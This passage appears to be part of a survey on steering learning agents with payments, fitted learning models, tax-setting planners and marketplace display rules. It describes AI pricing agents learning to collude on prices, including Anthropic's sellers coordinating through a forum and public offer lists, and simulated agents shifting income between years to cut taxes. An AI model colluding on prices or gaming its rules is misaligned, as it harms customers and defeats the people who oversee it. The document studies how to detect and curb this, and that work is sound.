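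A target that isn't an equilibrium can require payments forever. Suppose the planner wants one agent to hunt stag and its partner to hunt hare. The stag hunter could gain 3 by switching and the hare hunter could gain 1, so the planner has to pay them a total of 4 in every round.

Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, prove a similar limit for two agents who decide whether to invest without knowing if conditions are good or bad. For some targets, payments that shrink to zero are not enough, even if the planner also sends the agents signals about conditions. Giving the agents a carefully designed round of information before play begins speeds up convergence, but only by a constant factor. For example, if this raises an agent's initial chance of choosing the right one of two actions from 50% to 90%, and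 the planner accepts a 5% risk that the guarantee fails, their formula gives an upper bound on the steering gap that is about 28% lower at any given time.

### Steering before the target is known

A planner may know its objective, such as maximizing the agents' total earnings, without knowing which equilibrium best achieves it. The planner could find that equilibrium first, but in a large game this takes far more computation than a single round of learning. The section on the harms of central intervention discusses whose interests the objective should reflect.

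Zhang and colleagues let the planner learn alongside the agents instead. It starts with provisional recommendations and adjusts them after each round. Recommendations score well if they would achieve the planner's objective when followed. They lose points if the agents would gain by doing what they have just done instead of following them. In this way the agents' own departures show the planner which recommendations they have reason to ignore. The method needs to see full strategies, except in games with one simultaneous move, and it converges more slowly than steering to a known target:

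| Setting | Limit on a single payment | Average payment shrinks like | Rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous move | fixed | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Several moves, full strategies visible | fixed | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Several moves, only played moves visible | grows like T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |
| Full strategies visible, target not yet known | fixed | T^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |

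All these results assume that the planner knows what each outcome is worth to the agents. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes that assumption for games with one simultaneous move. The planner keeps lowering the payment for whatever an agent does most and raising it for the other actions, until the agent has no reason to favour any action. If an agent values action A at 0.9 and action B at 0.4, the average payment for B ends up 0.5 higher than for A, so the planner can infer how much more the agent values A.

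A no-regret learner may respond late to payments, so the planner can't rely on the simpler method of raising the payment for B until the agent switches. If the agent has already earned much more than any fixed action would have, it can ignore new payments for a long time and still have no regret overall. With several agents, the planner therefore marks its experiments with signals, and the proof assumes that agents have no regret under each signal separately. The planner pays all but one agent to keep their actions fixed, studies the remaining agent, and repeats this for every combination of the others' actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 possible combinations, and the number of rounds needed grows at least roughly in proportion to that number. The payments needed for learning grow with the number of rounds.

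Once this planner knows the payoffs, it computes the best outcome and steers the agents to it, paying slightly more than its estimates require in case they are wrong. It may also keep paying permanently if the result is worth the expense. In the example of one stag hunter and one hare hunter, it would keep paying 4 per round if no other outcome gave it more after payments.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether a planner that sees only the moves played could find the target while steering in a game with several moves. Yorulmaz and Başar show that it can, even without knowing the payoffs. Their planner sets aside about 1,000 of the first 10,000 rounds, and about 32,000 of the first million, to learn the payoffs. Apart from slowly growing factors, the average payment over T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/8), the same rate as in the third row of the table.

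In tests of the method over 20 runs of a two-agent stag hunt with a threshold of 67%, the agents learned to follow recommendations after the first few updates. But the recommendations were close to random at first and shifted towards stag only gradually, as the planner's calculations improved. For a while, the agents obeyed almost perfectly but still did not hunt stag together. A planner using this method should therefore track the value of the outcomes as well as obedience.

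### When to use payments and what to check first

Payments suit a planner who can't retrain the agents but can observe what they do and pay according to the outcome. The behaviour the planner wants should already be an equilibrium, and the group should run long enough for the payments to fade. Payments also work sooner than the changes in attitudes to risk described earlier.

To test whether the agents are no-regret learners, the planner can use its own records to calculate each agent's average regret against the others' actual choices, including payments. This average should fall towards zero or below as the scheme continues. It should be calculated from when payments begin, since the guarantee covers that period.

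The colluding sellers in the previous section's worked example would fail this test. Each could have earned 50 more per round by undercutting its rival's actual price, so its regret kept growing. The guarantee does not cover such agents, and offering them payments that depend on what their partners do would be risky.

In the stag hunt, if the other payoffs stay the same, a conditional payment above 5 lets two agents earn more by taking turns to hunt hare than by always hunting stag together. Suppose the planner raises the payment from 3.5 to 6 to be safe. Two agents that always hunt stag earn a total of 8 per round. If they take turns to hunt hare, they earn 3 + 6 = 9. No-regret learners would not keep this up, because each would have regret for its turns as hare hunter, but agents that can make agreements might.

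Paying too little can also fail. If hare is worth 3.6 to the agents instead of the estimated 3, a payment of 3.5 makes stag the better choice only when more than 20% of partners hunt stag, and a group that starts below 20% goes back to hare. The planner should therefore check its estimate of the payoffs before setting the amount, for example by offering a single agent different payments while its partners' actions stay fixed.

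The same trial would show whether the agents treat the payments as rewards at all. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Yorulmaz and Başar used learning algorithms that treat a payment like any other reward. A language-model agent may instead process a payment as more text in its prompt, and the pricing experiments in the previous section showed how much a prompt's wording can matter. Before relying on payments, a planner could give fresh copies of the agent the same choice while varying the size of the payment and the wording of the offer. If the agents' choices depend more on the wording than on the amount, the calculations in this section will not predict their behavior.

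## Steering when the learning rule has to be estimated

Some agents fail the regret test described in the previous section, and others have not run long enough to show whether they pass. A planner can still steer these agents if it can predict how a payment offered now will change what they do next, which requires a model of how they learn. Some methods assume a learning rule and read the agents' internal settings, others choose from a list of candidate rules, and others fit a rule to a few observations.

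### Looking one update ahead

A planner that learns by ordinary trial and error has trouble learning when to pay. Suppose its objective is to maximise V, the agents' total earnings before payments. A payment changes V only in later rounds, after the agents have learned from it, so the planner gets no immediate reward for paying.

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, get round this by having the planner predict the agents' next update. They assume that each agent i has parameters θᵢ that determine its strategy, and that it changes them in the direction that increases its own earnings fastest, payments included. The planner then changes its own parameters, θₚ, by

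Δθₚ = ηₚ Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV

Here Vᵢᵖ is agent i's expected payment, and ηᵢ and ηₚ are the agent's and planner's step sizes. The last term, ∇ᵢV, measures how the group's total would change if agent i's parameters changed. The term in brackets measures how a change in the planner's parameters would alter agent i's next update. If the product of these two terms is positive, the change pushes the agent in a direction that benefits the group, so the planner makes it.

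In the prisoner's dilemma that Baumann and colleagues use, both agents get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so the pair gains 2. Suppose each agent cooperates with probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ), currently 25%, and the planner offers a bonus b for cooperating. At 25%, a small increase in θ raises this probability by 0.1875 times as much. With a step size of 0.01, each agent's next update to θ is 0.01 × 0.1875 × (b − 1), so raising b by 1 adds about 0.0019 to the update. The pair's total payoff V rises by 2 × 0.1875, or 0.375, per unit of θ. Both effects are positive, so the planner keeps raising b, and once b passes 1 the agents start to cooperate more often.

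The full planner sets a separate payment for each outcome, which can be a bonus or a fine. Its objective includes a small penalty on the size of these payments.

### What happened when the planner switched off

Baumann and colleagues ran pairs of agents through 4,000 rounds of three games, then switched the planner off for another 4,000. One game was Chicken, in which an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator but would rather cooperate with a defector than defect too. In every game, mutual cooperation paid each agent 3 and mutual defection 1. The last three columns show how likely both agents were to cooperate, averaged over ten runs:

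| Game | Lone defector earns | Lone cooperator earns | No planner | With planner | After switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 2 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 0 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted in the stag hunt because it is an equilibrium there. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice once more than half of an agent's partners cooperate, and the planner had brought the agents far past that point. In Chicken, results varied widely between runs, but the pair's total earnings fell by less than 5% on average because one defector and one cooperator still earn 5.5 between them.

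The prisoner's dilemma is the case in which low spending is most likely to mislead a planner into thinking the agents no longer need it. The planner first rewarded cooperation. Once most choices were cooperative, fining defection became cheaper because there was little left to fine, and the planner's payments fell towards zero. But the threat of a fine was still sustaining cooperation, which collapsed without that threat.

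The planner was less reliable when it could only move money between the agents. Mutual cooperation in the stag hunt averaged 69%, and the spread is consistent with about seven in ten runs ending near 99% and the rest near zero. Redistribution cannot make mutual defection less attractive to both agents at once, which Baumann and colleagues suggest is necessary in the stag hunt.

The method also requires the planner to know each agent's parameters and how the agent updates them. When the planner estimated the effects of its payments from samples of play instead of calculating them exactly, mutual cooperation fell to 61% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52% in Chicken. It stayed at 96% in the stag hunt, but average payments per round rose from 0.45 to 4.89. Baumann and colleagues propose inferring hidden parameters from the agents' actions, but leave testing this to later work. The version with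 exact calculation also produced cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with ten agents.

### Choosing among candidate learning rules

A planner often knows roughly how its agents learn but not the details, such as how fast. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) gives the planner a list of candidate learning rules, one of which must be correct. The agents are *Markovian*, meaning that an agent's next strategy depends only on its current strategy and the current rewards, including payments. This includes agents that learn by multiplicative weights but excludes an agent that reacts to something it remembers from 50 rounds ago.

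The planner can practise on simulations of every candidate rule but gets only one run with the real agents, since it cannot reset them. Before that run, it searches for a payment strategy that maximises the average, over all candidates, of

β × (value of the agents' final strategies) − (total payments)

The value can be the agents' total earnings or their closeness to a target. The steering gap is how far this value falls short of its maximum at the end of the run. Unlike in the previous section, earlier behaviour does not count towards it.

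The weight β sets how much extra cost the planner will accept to reduce the gap. Suppose one strategy leaves a gap of 0.02 and costs 8, and another leaves a gap of 0.001 and costs 11. The second is better only if β × 0.019 is more than 3, so β must be above about 158. A planner that cares mainly about reaching the target should therefore set β high. Huang and colleagues prove that if some strategy can get close enough to the target under every candidate rule, the planner's strategy will too when β is high enough. For any β, no other strategy can improve on the planner's gap or cost under one candidate rule without worsening the gap or the cost under that rule or another.

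When the list of candidate learning rules is short, the planner updates a probability for each one and bases its payments on these probabilities. In one test, the agents played a stag hunt and their learning rate varied randomly around a mean of either 0.7 or 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The planner could observe a sample of the learning rate after each update. If it starts with a probability of 50% for each rule and observes 0.6, the probability of the slower rule rises to 70%. After ten observations, it would typically be more than 99% sure which rule the agents follow.

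The table compares this planner with two others that each assumed one of the rules. A run counts as on target if the steering gap is at most 0.01:

| Planner | Slow learners: on target | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: on target | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Assumes fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Updates its probabilities | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

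If the planner overestimates how fast the agents learn, they nearly always fall short of the target, while underestimating it wastes 46% more money. Updating the probabilities largely avoids both problems, although the planner still missed the target in 13% of runs with slow learners.

### Payments that reveal how agents learn

Keeping a probability for every candidate learning rule becomes impractical when there are many candidates. In that case, Huang and colleagues split the run into two phases. In the exploration phase, the planner chooses payments that will reveal the agents' learning rule. In the steering phase, it steers the agents based on the most likely candidate.

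They tested this with ten agents, some of which might be greedy, meaning they would slow their learning when payments rose above a threshold, which could prolong the payments. Each agent was one of three types, giving 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. The planner could not identify the greedy agents with small payments because they behaved like the others until payments passed the threshold. If it missed them, it would later offer large payments to speed up learning and slow it instead.

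The planner identified nearly all the types within 30 of the 500 steps when it used payments designed to separate them, but needed more than 300 steps with random payments. With the designed payments, its final gap and cost were close to those of a planner that knew the types from the start. Huang and colleagues built this test to make exploration hard, so the advantage over random payments may be smaller elsewhere.

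In most of these tests, the planner could read the agents' exact strategies. Huang and colleagues also trained a planner that saw only recent behaviour, in a stag hunt on a 3 × 3 grid. The agents used neural networks with thousands of parameters, and the planner watched 256 episodes between changes to its payments. It steered them towards hunting the stag, but the researchers had trained it on the same learning rule the agents used. The experiment therefore does not show that a planner can steer agents when its observations are limited and their learning rule is also uncertain.

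The planner has no protection if the true learning rule is missing from its list of candidates. It can at least check whether even the best candidate keeps predicting badly, and stop steering if it does. Some work avoids the further restriction that the learning rule must be Markovian. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) returns to no-regret agents, in populations so large that each agent responds to the overall distribution of behaviour. It considers a planner that doesn't know the dynamics in advance.

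### Fitting a rule from a few observations

*Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) estimates the agents' learning rule without a list of candidates. Its planner makes small random changes to the payoffs, records the agents' strategies and how fast those strategies change, and fits a polynomial that predicts the rate of change from the strategies and payments.

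Four or five observations would normally be too few for such a fit, because many polynomials would match them. The planner rules most of these out by requiring that probabilities stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and that agents shift towards strategies that currently earn more. The planner needs to know the game's payoffs to apply the second requirement.

It then chooses payments by *model predictive control*, a method from engineering. The planner forecasts the results of different payment sequences over a short horizon and selects the best one. It applies only the first payment in that sequence, measures the agents again and makes a new plan. Each sequence gets a penalty:

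penalty = Σ(distance from target)² + c₁ Σ(payment)² + c₂ Σ(change in payment)²

The weight c₁ discourages large payments, and c₂ discourages sudden changes. Offers count towards this penalty even if nobody collects them.

### One cycle of fitting, planning and acting

Take the stag hunt from the first section, where stag is better only if more than 75% of partners hunt it. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that two identical agents both hunt stag 60% of the time, and that the planner has narrowed their learning rule down to the replicator equation with an unknown speed k:

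change in p = k × p(1 − p) × (stag's earnings − hare's earnings)

Here p is the probability of hunting stag. With a positive k, the equation satisfies both constraints in this example.

1. Fitting: With no payment, stag earns 2.4 and hare 3, and the planner sees p fall by 2.9 percentage points. It then offers 0.5 for hunting stag alone, and p falls by a further 2.5 points. Both observations imply a k of about 0.2.
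2. Planning: The agents now hunt stag 54.7% of the time. The planner compares three constant offers over the next three rounds, with c₁ = 0.002 and, for simplicity, c₂ = 0:

| Offer for hunting stag alone | Forecast for p over three rounds | Distance penalty | Payment penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51%, 46%, 40% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 55%, 56%, 56% | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 60%, 64%, 69% | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

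3. Acting: The planner offers 4 for one round only. If p reaches 58% instead of the predicted 60%, the next plan starts from 58%.

Frequent measurement keeps small errors in the model from building up. It doesn't correct the model itself, so the planner has to return to the first step if its forecasts keep missing in the same direction.

The planner's choice depends as much on the weights as on the fit. If c₁ were 0.05, offering nothing would have the lowest penalty, and the planner would let the group slide towards hare. A longer horizon would help because the planner's calculation would then include more of the eventual benefit of reaching 75%.

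### How well the fitted model worked

In a similar stag hunt, Canyakmaz and colleagues fitted the model to four observations and steered two agents to hunt stag from starting probabilities of 40% and 30%. Across 100 starting points, the agents ended on average about 0.02 percentage points from the target. A regression without the constraints left them 78 points away, and a small neural network that treated the constraints as penalties left them about 66 points away. Both alternatives also spent more than 20 times as much.

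The method also steered the chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors described earlier, using 11 observations and payments on only four of the nine outcomes. Model predictive control suits that game because it needs only short forecasts.

Matching pennies was harder. One run with six observations reached the equilibrium, but across 100 starting points the agents ended about 10 percentage points away from it on average, even with 50 observations. Part of the error may arise because a polynomial can only approximate the rule these agents used, whereas the true rule in the stag hunt and rock-paper-scissors was a polynomial.

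All these games had two players. With more agents, the number of quantities to fit grows quickly, and Canyakmaz and colleagues leave larger groups to future work.

### When the planner and the agents learn together

A planner in a complicated environment may have no usable formula for how agents respond, but it can learn from repeated simulations in which the agents learn too. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) did this in *The AI Economist* with 4 or 10 agents that gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner set the tax rates for fixed income brackets, and the revenue went back to the agents in equal shares. The planner and the agents used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The planner could see trades but not the agents' skills.

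Learning can be unstable when the planner and the agents both learn, because each side changes the problem the other is trying to solve. Suppose that workers earn 100 in total and a planner that tries to maximize revenue taxes them at 20%, collecting 20. When it raises the rate to 50%, revenue first jumps to 50. The workers then learn to work less, so their income drops to 30 and revenue falls to 15. If the planner returns to 20%, it collects only 6 at first, because the workers have not yet learned to work more again. A planner that judges each rate by its immediate revenue would therefore prefer 50%, although 20% brings in more once the workers have adjusted.

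Exploration adds to the problem, since each side's experiments disturb the other's measurements. Agents may also learn to do nothing if taxes are high early in training. Before they have learned to earn much, working under high taxes makes them worse off, so they stop and never discover how to earn more.

Zheng and colleagues therefore trained in stages. They introduced the penalty for working gradually, then the taxes, and kept the tax rates highly random at first so that agents learned to respond to many schedules. The planner began to optimise the rates only after about 30 million steps. When it started too early, it failed to improve. Even with staged training, the planner's results varied widely before settling.

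By the end of training, the planner did better than the economist Saez's standard formula for optimal taxes. It scored 12% higher with 4 agents and 8.6% higher with 10 on a measure that multiplies equality by productivity. On a measure based on the agents' own utility, it scored 8% higher with 4 agents and 2% higher with 10. In a simple one-step economy where Saez's formula should be optimal, the planner arrived at nearly the same tax rates as the formula, which suggests that its training worked.

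Saez's formula did worse in the larger economy partly because it assumes that agents' responses are independent. When the highest earner's taxes rose, that agent bought fewer materials, and the incomes of the poorest agents fell. A standard regression estimated the sensitivity of income to taxes at 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. A planner that measures each agent's response separately may therefore badly misjudge the response of the group.

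The agents also learned to pay less tax by moving income between years. The planner still improved welfare because it had trained against agents that did this, but it would not have been prepared for tactics that the simulation did not allow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the result depends on the simulation allowing the tactics that agents would use, and adds that the ranking of tax schedules depends on which measure of welfare the planner uses.

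### Planners and workers built on language models

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) built a similar economy from language-model agents. One agent set taxes and up to 100 others chose how many hours to work, all running the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The agents adapted by using records of earlier choices and results, which were included in their prompts.

Their experiments give the clearest measurement of how long a planner should wait between changes:

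| Steps between tax changes | Share of optimal welfare |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

The runs with short intervals were also shorter, but the planner still had 30 to 40 chances to change taxes in each, so too few attempts is probably not why they did poorly. After a tax change, the workers kept improving for about 120 steps, which matches the point where waiting longer brought no further gain. A planner in another setting could find its interval by making one change and timing how long the agents take to settle.

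A planner that waits for agents to reach an equilibrium can respond too late when conditions change quickly. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* contrasts methods that rely on this convergence, and so separate learning and incentives into two timescales, with methods that learn and choose incentives in a single loop. The single loop can react sooner, but the planner must then account for observing agents in transition.

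The planner's prompt also affected welfare. Karten and colleagues normally told the planner both to try new tax rates and to settle on those that had worked best. Welfare fell from 84.9% of the optimum to 63.0% when they removed the instruction to settle, and to 77.9% when they removed the instruction to try new rates.

Karten and colleagues say in their abstract that the planner improved on Saez's solution, but their detailed results show the opposite. With the seven US tax brackets, the planner raised welfare by 93% over current US rates, while a schedule tuned by trying variations on the planner's schedule raised it by 114%. The language model provided a good starting point, which ordinary search then improved.

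These workers may have been easier to steer than most language-model agents. Their prompts sometimes included the conclusion to draw from past results, for instance that working less had lowered their utility, so they should work more. The environment therefore supplied part of the learning rule. Agents that have to interpret their own results could respond more slowly or draw a different conclusion.

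For such agents, a planner would have to measure the response itself. The majority-force formula from the section on conformity shows that this is possible for agents without memory. To use the formula for steering, the planner would also need to measure how payments shift the agents' bias. Memory makes this harder. In the naming game, an agent's next choice depended on the order of its earlier failures, so a model based only on its current choice would be wrong. The planner would have to model the contents of the agents' memory or limit what they remember.

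Language-model agents make it easier to compare mechanisms, because the same model can be used unchanged under each one. *CoopEval* (2026) points out that designers have to build a reinforcement learner for a particular mechanism, so it is hard to say what would count as the same agent under another. The benchmark tests six language models under four families of mechanisms in four social dilemmas.

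### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Largest test | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look one update ahead (Baumann and colleagues) | Agents' parameters and how they update them | 10 agents, one-move game | Cooperation falls and payments rise when the planner estimates its effects |
| Choose among candidates (Huang and colleagues) | Payoffs, a list containing the true rule, and agents' strategies or recent behaviour | 10 agents, 59,049 candidates | Missed the target in 13% of runs with slow learners; no guarantee if the true rule is missing |
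| Fit and re-plan (Canyakmaz and colleagues) | Payoffs and 4–11 measurements of strategies and their rates of change | 2 agents, three actions each | Average final error of 10 percentage points in matching pennies |
| Learn together in simulation (Zheng and colleagues) | A realistic simulator and up to a billion training samples | 10 agents, 1,000 steps per episode | Planner fails to improve if it starts too early |
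| Language-model planner (Karten and colleagues) | Incomes, utilities and results of earlier tax rates | 100 agents, one small model | Poor results when taxes change before workers adjust |

An owner that can read its agents' parameters can choose from the most steering methods. The simplest is to look one update ahead, provided the agents learn by following the gradient of their earnings. A marketplace that sees only actions has to estimate the agents' strategies from repeated choices before it can use most of the other methods. This takes time, and fast learners may have changed their strategies before the estimates are accurate.

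The planner can test its model with a small payment before relying on it. It records a forecast for each of the next few rounds, then checks whether the forecasts were more accurate than a guess that nothing would change. If they were not, there is little reason to trust the model's predictions about large payments. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because agents like the greedy ones in Huang and colleagues' experiment respond normally to small payments and differently to large ones. The planner should therefore raise payments in steps and repeat the test at each level.

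## Changing market rules and communication channels

A planner can also change a group's behaviour without paying the agents or altering how they learn. For example, an online marketplace decides which sellers its customers see, and the operator of a group of agents decides what the agents can read and whom they can message. Most experiments with such rules involve the learning sellers described earlier, which keep their prices above the competitive level.

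### Showing customers only the cheapest seller

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied two rules that a marketplace can use to give more visibility to sellers that cut their prices. Under the simpler rule, the platform shows customers only the cheapest product, or the cheapest few, and chooses at random when sellers tie. The figures below come from the 2020 working-paper version.

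If sellers compete, this rule should push prices down to cost. Customers have fewer products to choose from, but in theory they still gain if the platform shows more than about 37% of all products.

The rule can fail when patient sellers collude. Take two sellers with a unit cost of 1 and the demand formula that Johnson and colleagues used for fairly distinct products. If the platform shows only one of them, the most profitable price is about 1.80, which earns that seller 0.552 per round. When both charge 1.80, the platform picks one at random each round, so each earns 0.276 on average. A seller that charges slightly less earns about 0.552 for one round. Its rival then drops its price to cost, and neither seller makes a profit again.

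If each round's profit counts for 95% as much as the previous round's, colluding forever is worth 0.276/0.05, or 5.52. That is ten times what the seller gets by undercutting its rival. Undercutting is the better choice only if the next round's profit counts for less than half as much as this round's.

The rule lowers the collusive price slightly, from 1.93 with both products on display to 1.80 with one. But *consumer surplus*, the value customers get from their purchases beyond the price they pay, falls by 11% in this example because customers have less choice.

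### Rewarding past price cuts

Under the second rule, the platform keeps showing a seller that has cut its price as long as the seller doesn't raise that price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed margin.

Suppose the margin is 0.30 and the two sellers are again colluding at 1.80. One of them cuts its price to 1.79 and gets all the customers. In the next round it lowers its price to 1.30. Its rival can now take its place only by charging less than 1.00, which is below cost, so the rival has no profitable way to punish it. The seller keeps every customer and earns 0.283 per round, slightly more than it made by colluding:

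| | Colludes at 1.80 | Undercuts, simple rule | Undercuts, rule with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.276 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Each later round | 0.276 | 0 | 0.283 |
| Discounted total | 5.5 | 0.55 | 5.9 |

Undercutting is now profitable no matter how patient the seller is. Johnson and colleagues use a similar argument to show that no agreement on a price above cost can hold, provided the margin is large enough.

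### Simulated effects on prices and customers

The researchers tested both rules on pairs of Q-learning sellers, applying each rule to some customers and showing both products to the rest. The table gives changes relative to no rule. For the rule with a margin, it gives results for the share of customers at which applying the rule worked best, which was 96% for distinct products and 99% for close substitutes.

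| | Distinct products: price | Distinct products: consumer surplus | Close substitutes: price | Close substitutes: consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, all customers | −7% | −7% | −8% | +35% |
| Rule with margin | −18% | +25% | −15% | +75% |

Customers lose little by seeing only one of two similar products, which helps to explain why even the simple rule benefited them in that case. However, a larger percentage gain in consumer surplus does not necessarily mean a price closer to the competitive level. With distinct products, the rule with a margin lowered the price to about 1.38, below the 1.47 that competing sellers would charge without any rule. With close substitutes, consumer surplus rose more, but the price was still about 1.48, far above the competitive level of 1.10.

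The results also depended on how the sellers learned. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, applying the rules to 70% of customers. With distinct products, the simple rule raised consumer surplus in 13% of the combinations, and the rule with a margin raised it in 68%. With three sellers, the figures were 0% and 98%. In the published abstract, Johnson and colleagues say the more sophisticated rules succeeded because they disrupted sellers' ability to rotate demand and split the industry's profits.

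Much of the gain disappeared when the platform applied the rule with a margin to every customer. A seller that no customer saw then earned nothing across a wide range of prices, so it could not learn by experimenting which price would win customers back. Too large a margin caused a similar problem. The sellers also did not know which of them currently had the advantage. When the researchers told them, the best gain in consumer surplus with distinct products rose from 25% to 50%. A platform that adopts such a rule should therefore explain it to sellers and leave every seller some customers whose choices respond to its price.

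A platform may have little reason to adopt the rule, because revenue per customer fell in these simulations. A platform that takes a share of revenue would break even only if each 1% rise in consumer surplus attracted about 2% more customers when products are distinct, or 0.3% more when they are close substitutes. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces*, studied a platform that learns which sellers to promote to maximise its own profit. The effect on collusion depended on whether its fees aligned it with customers or with sellers.

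Sellers can also buy visibility through advertising, and coordination on advertising bids can benefit customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), learning sellers coordinated on lower bids when customers found it hard to search. This reduced the sellers' costs, and prices ended up below the competitive level. A platform should check that coordination is hurting customers before trying to break it up.

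### A platform that learns its display rule

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) let the platform find its own rule by reinforcement learning. The platform sets a maximum price and shows every seller that charges no more than that, so customers can keep their full choice of products. In theory, a maximum just above cost is close to ideal for customers, but the platform doesn't know the sellers' costs.

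Training takes place in episodes:

1. The platform fixes its rule, and two Q-learning sellers adapt to it for 50,000 rounds. The platform receives no reward during this time.
2. The sellers stop learning for 30 rounds, and the platform's reward is the consumer surplus in those rounds.
3. The platform updates its rule and the sellers start exploring again.

The long first phase prevents the platform from judging a rule by the sellers' immediate reaction. A tax planner makes the same mistake when it measures revenue before workers have adjusted. When the platform received a reward in every round, while the sellers were still learning, it did no better than the rule with a margin.

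After about 1,000 episodes, the platform showed both sellers, and both charged 1.24, the lowest of their five possible prices that covered their cost. Consumer surplus was close to the highest level those prices allowed, and well above what either rule from Johnson and colleagues achieved. The learned rules did no better than the older ones when the platform could respond differently to the same prices within an episode, because the sellers could not learn how to react.

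The platform did equally well when it could see only prices and not the sellers' internal values, which Brero and colleagues call learning "in the wild". Training still took 50 million rounds, or 95 years of trading if sellers changed their prices once a minute. A real platform would have to train mostly in simulation, so its rule would depend on how closely the simulated sellers resembled the real ones.

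The learned rules could fail when sellers' costs changed. Brero and colleagues trained a platform with sellers whose unit cost was 1, then raised the cost to 1.38 or 1.67. A platform with one fixed maximum price kept excluding sellers who charged enough to cover the new cost, so customers could buy nothing and consumer surplus fell to zero.

The remedy was to let the maximum depend on sellers' current prices, and to replace those prices with random ones in about 40% of the scoring rounds. This trained the platform to allow prices that would not normally occur. The rule then let higher-cost sellers trade and still substantially limited collusion at the original cost level.

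However, a rule based only on current prices cannot distinguish collusion from high costs. Two sellers might charge 1.81 because their cost is 1.67, or because they are colluding with a cost of 1. Brero and colleagues suggest letting the platform remember earlier prices, which may carry information about costs. Their tests used only two sellers with identical costs, so they do not show whether the rule would treat a seller with higher costs fairly.

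### When to open a communication channel

A shared forum might have kept the agents from flooding Anthropic's job queue, because they could have agreed how often to poll. Anthropic cautions that this depends on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how willing the underlying model is to collaborate.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Using the Mythos Preview model, they found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, or small units of text. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The agents with the forum built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

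The comparison overstates the forum's advantage, because about half of the 266 flaws were in code that the independent agents were not instructed to search. In the code both groups covered, the cost per flaw was similar. The two groups found only 12 flaws in common, so a planner might gain by using both methods.

Agents that can communicate may still fail to share the facts they need to choose well. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that those known to all four favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running other Claude models 17–36% of the time.

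Agents can also use the same kind of channel to agree on prices, as Anthropic's pricing agents did. Before opening one, a planner should ask who would be harmed if the agents agreed with one another. Agents that agree to poll less often mainly help the group, whereas sellers that agree on a minimum price gain by charging their customers more. It therefore makes sense to open channels for groups like the polling agents and to deny rival sellers private ones.

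Some groups need to coordinate on one matter and compete on another, such as rival sellers that share a delivery system. A planner could give them a channel that accepts only a requested time slot and its length, and keep a public record of every message. This would make a price agreement harder to reach, but agents might still signal prices through the slots they request. Anthropic's experiments did not test such a restricted channel.

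Collusion may also continue after every direct channel is closed if prices stay visible. Anthropic's sellers, for example, used a public list of offers to match one another's prices.

### Delaying, coarsening or hiding prices

If sellers can coordinate through visible prices, an obvious response is to make those prices harder for them to see. In theory, showing them prices after a delay should help. Johnson and colleagues point out in their working paper that the ability to observe and change prices quickly has much the same effect on collusion as patience, because sellers can punish a price cut sooner.

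In the earlier example with the simple display rule, the delay would have to last at least 14 rounds to make undercutting worthwhile. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 0.552 in every round until the rival finds out. Its discounted earnings would be 5.37 after 13 hidden rounds and 5.66 after 14, compared with 5.52 from colluding. But the rival would notice at once that its own sales had stopped, so the platform would have to delay sales reports as well, which would leave honest sellers unable to manage their stock.

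The simulations described earlier give mixed, indirect evidence on hiding rivals' prices. Q-learning sellers without memory stayed close to the competitive level, but Abada and Lambin's electricity traders reached outcomes that looked collusive even though they saw only past market prices and their own payoffs. Hiding rivals' prices could stop sellers from punishing price cuts, but it would not correct sellers that overcharge by mistake. It is therefore most likely to help where the tests for collusion have found real retaliation.

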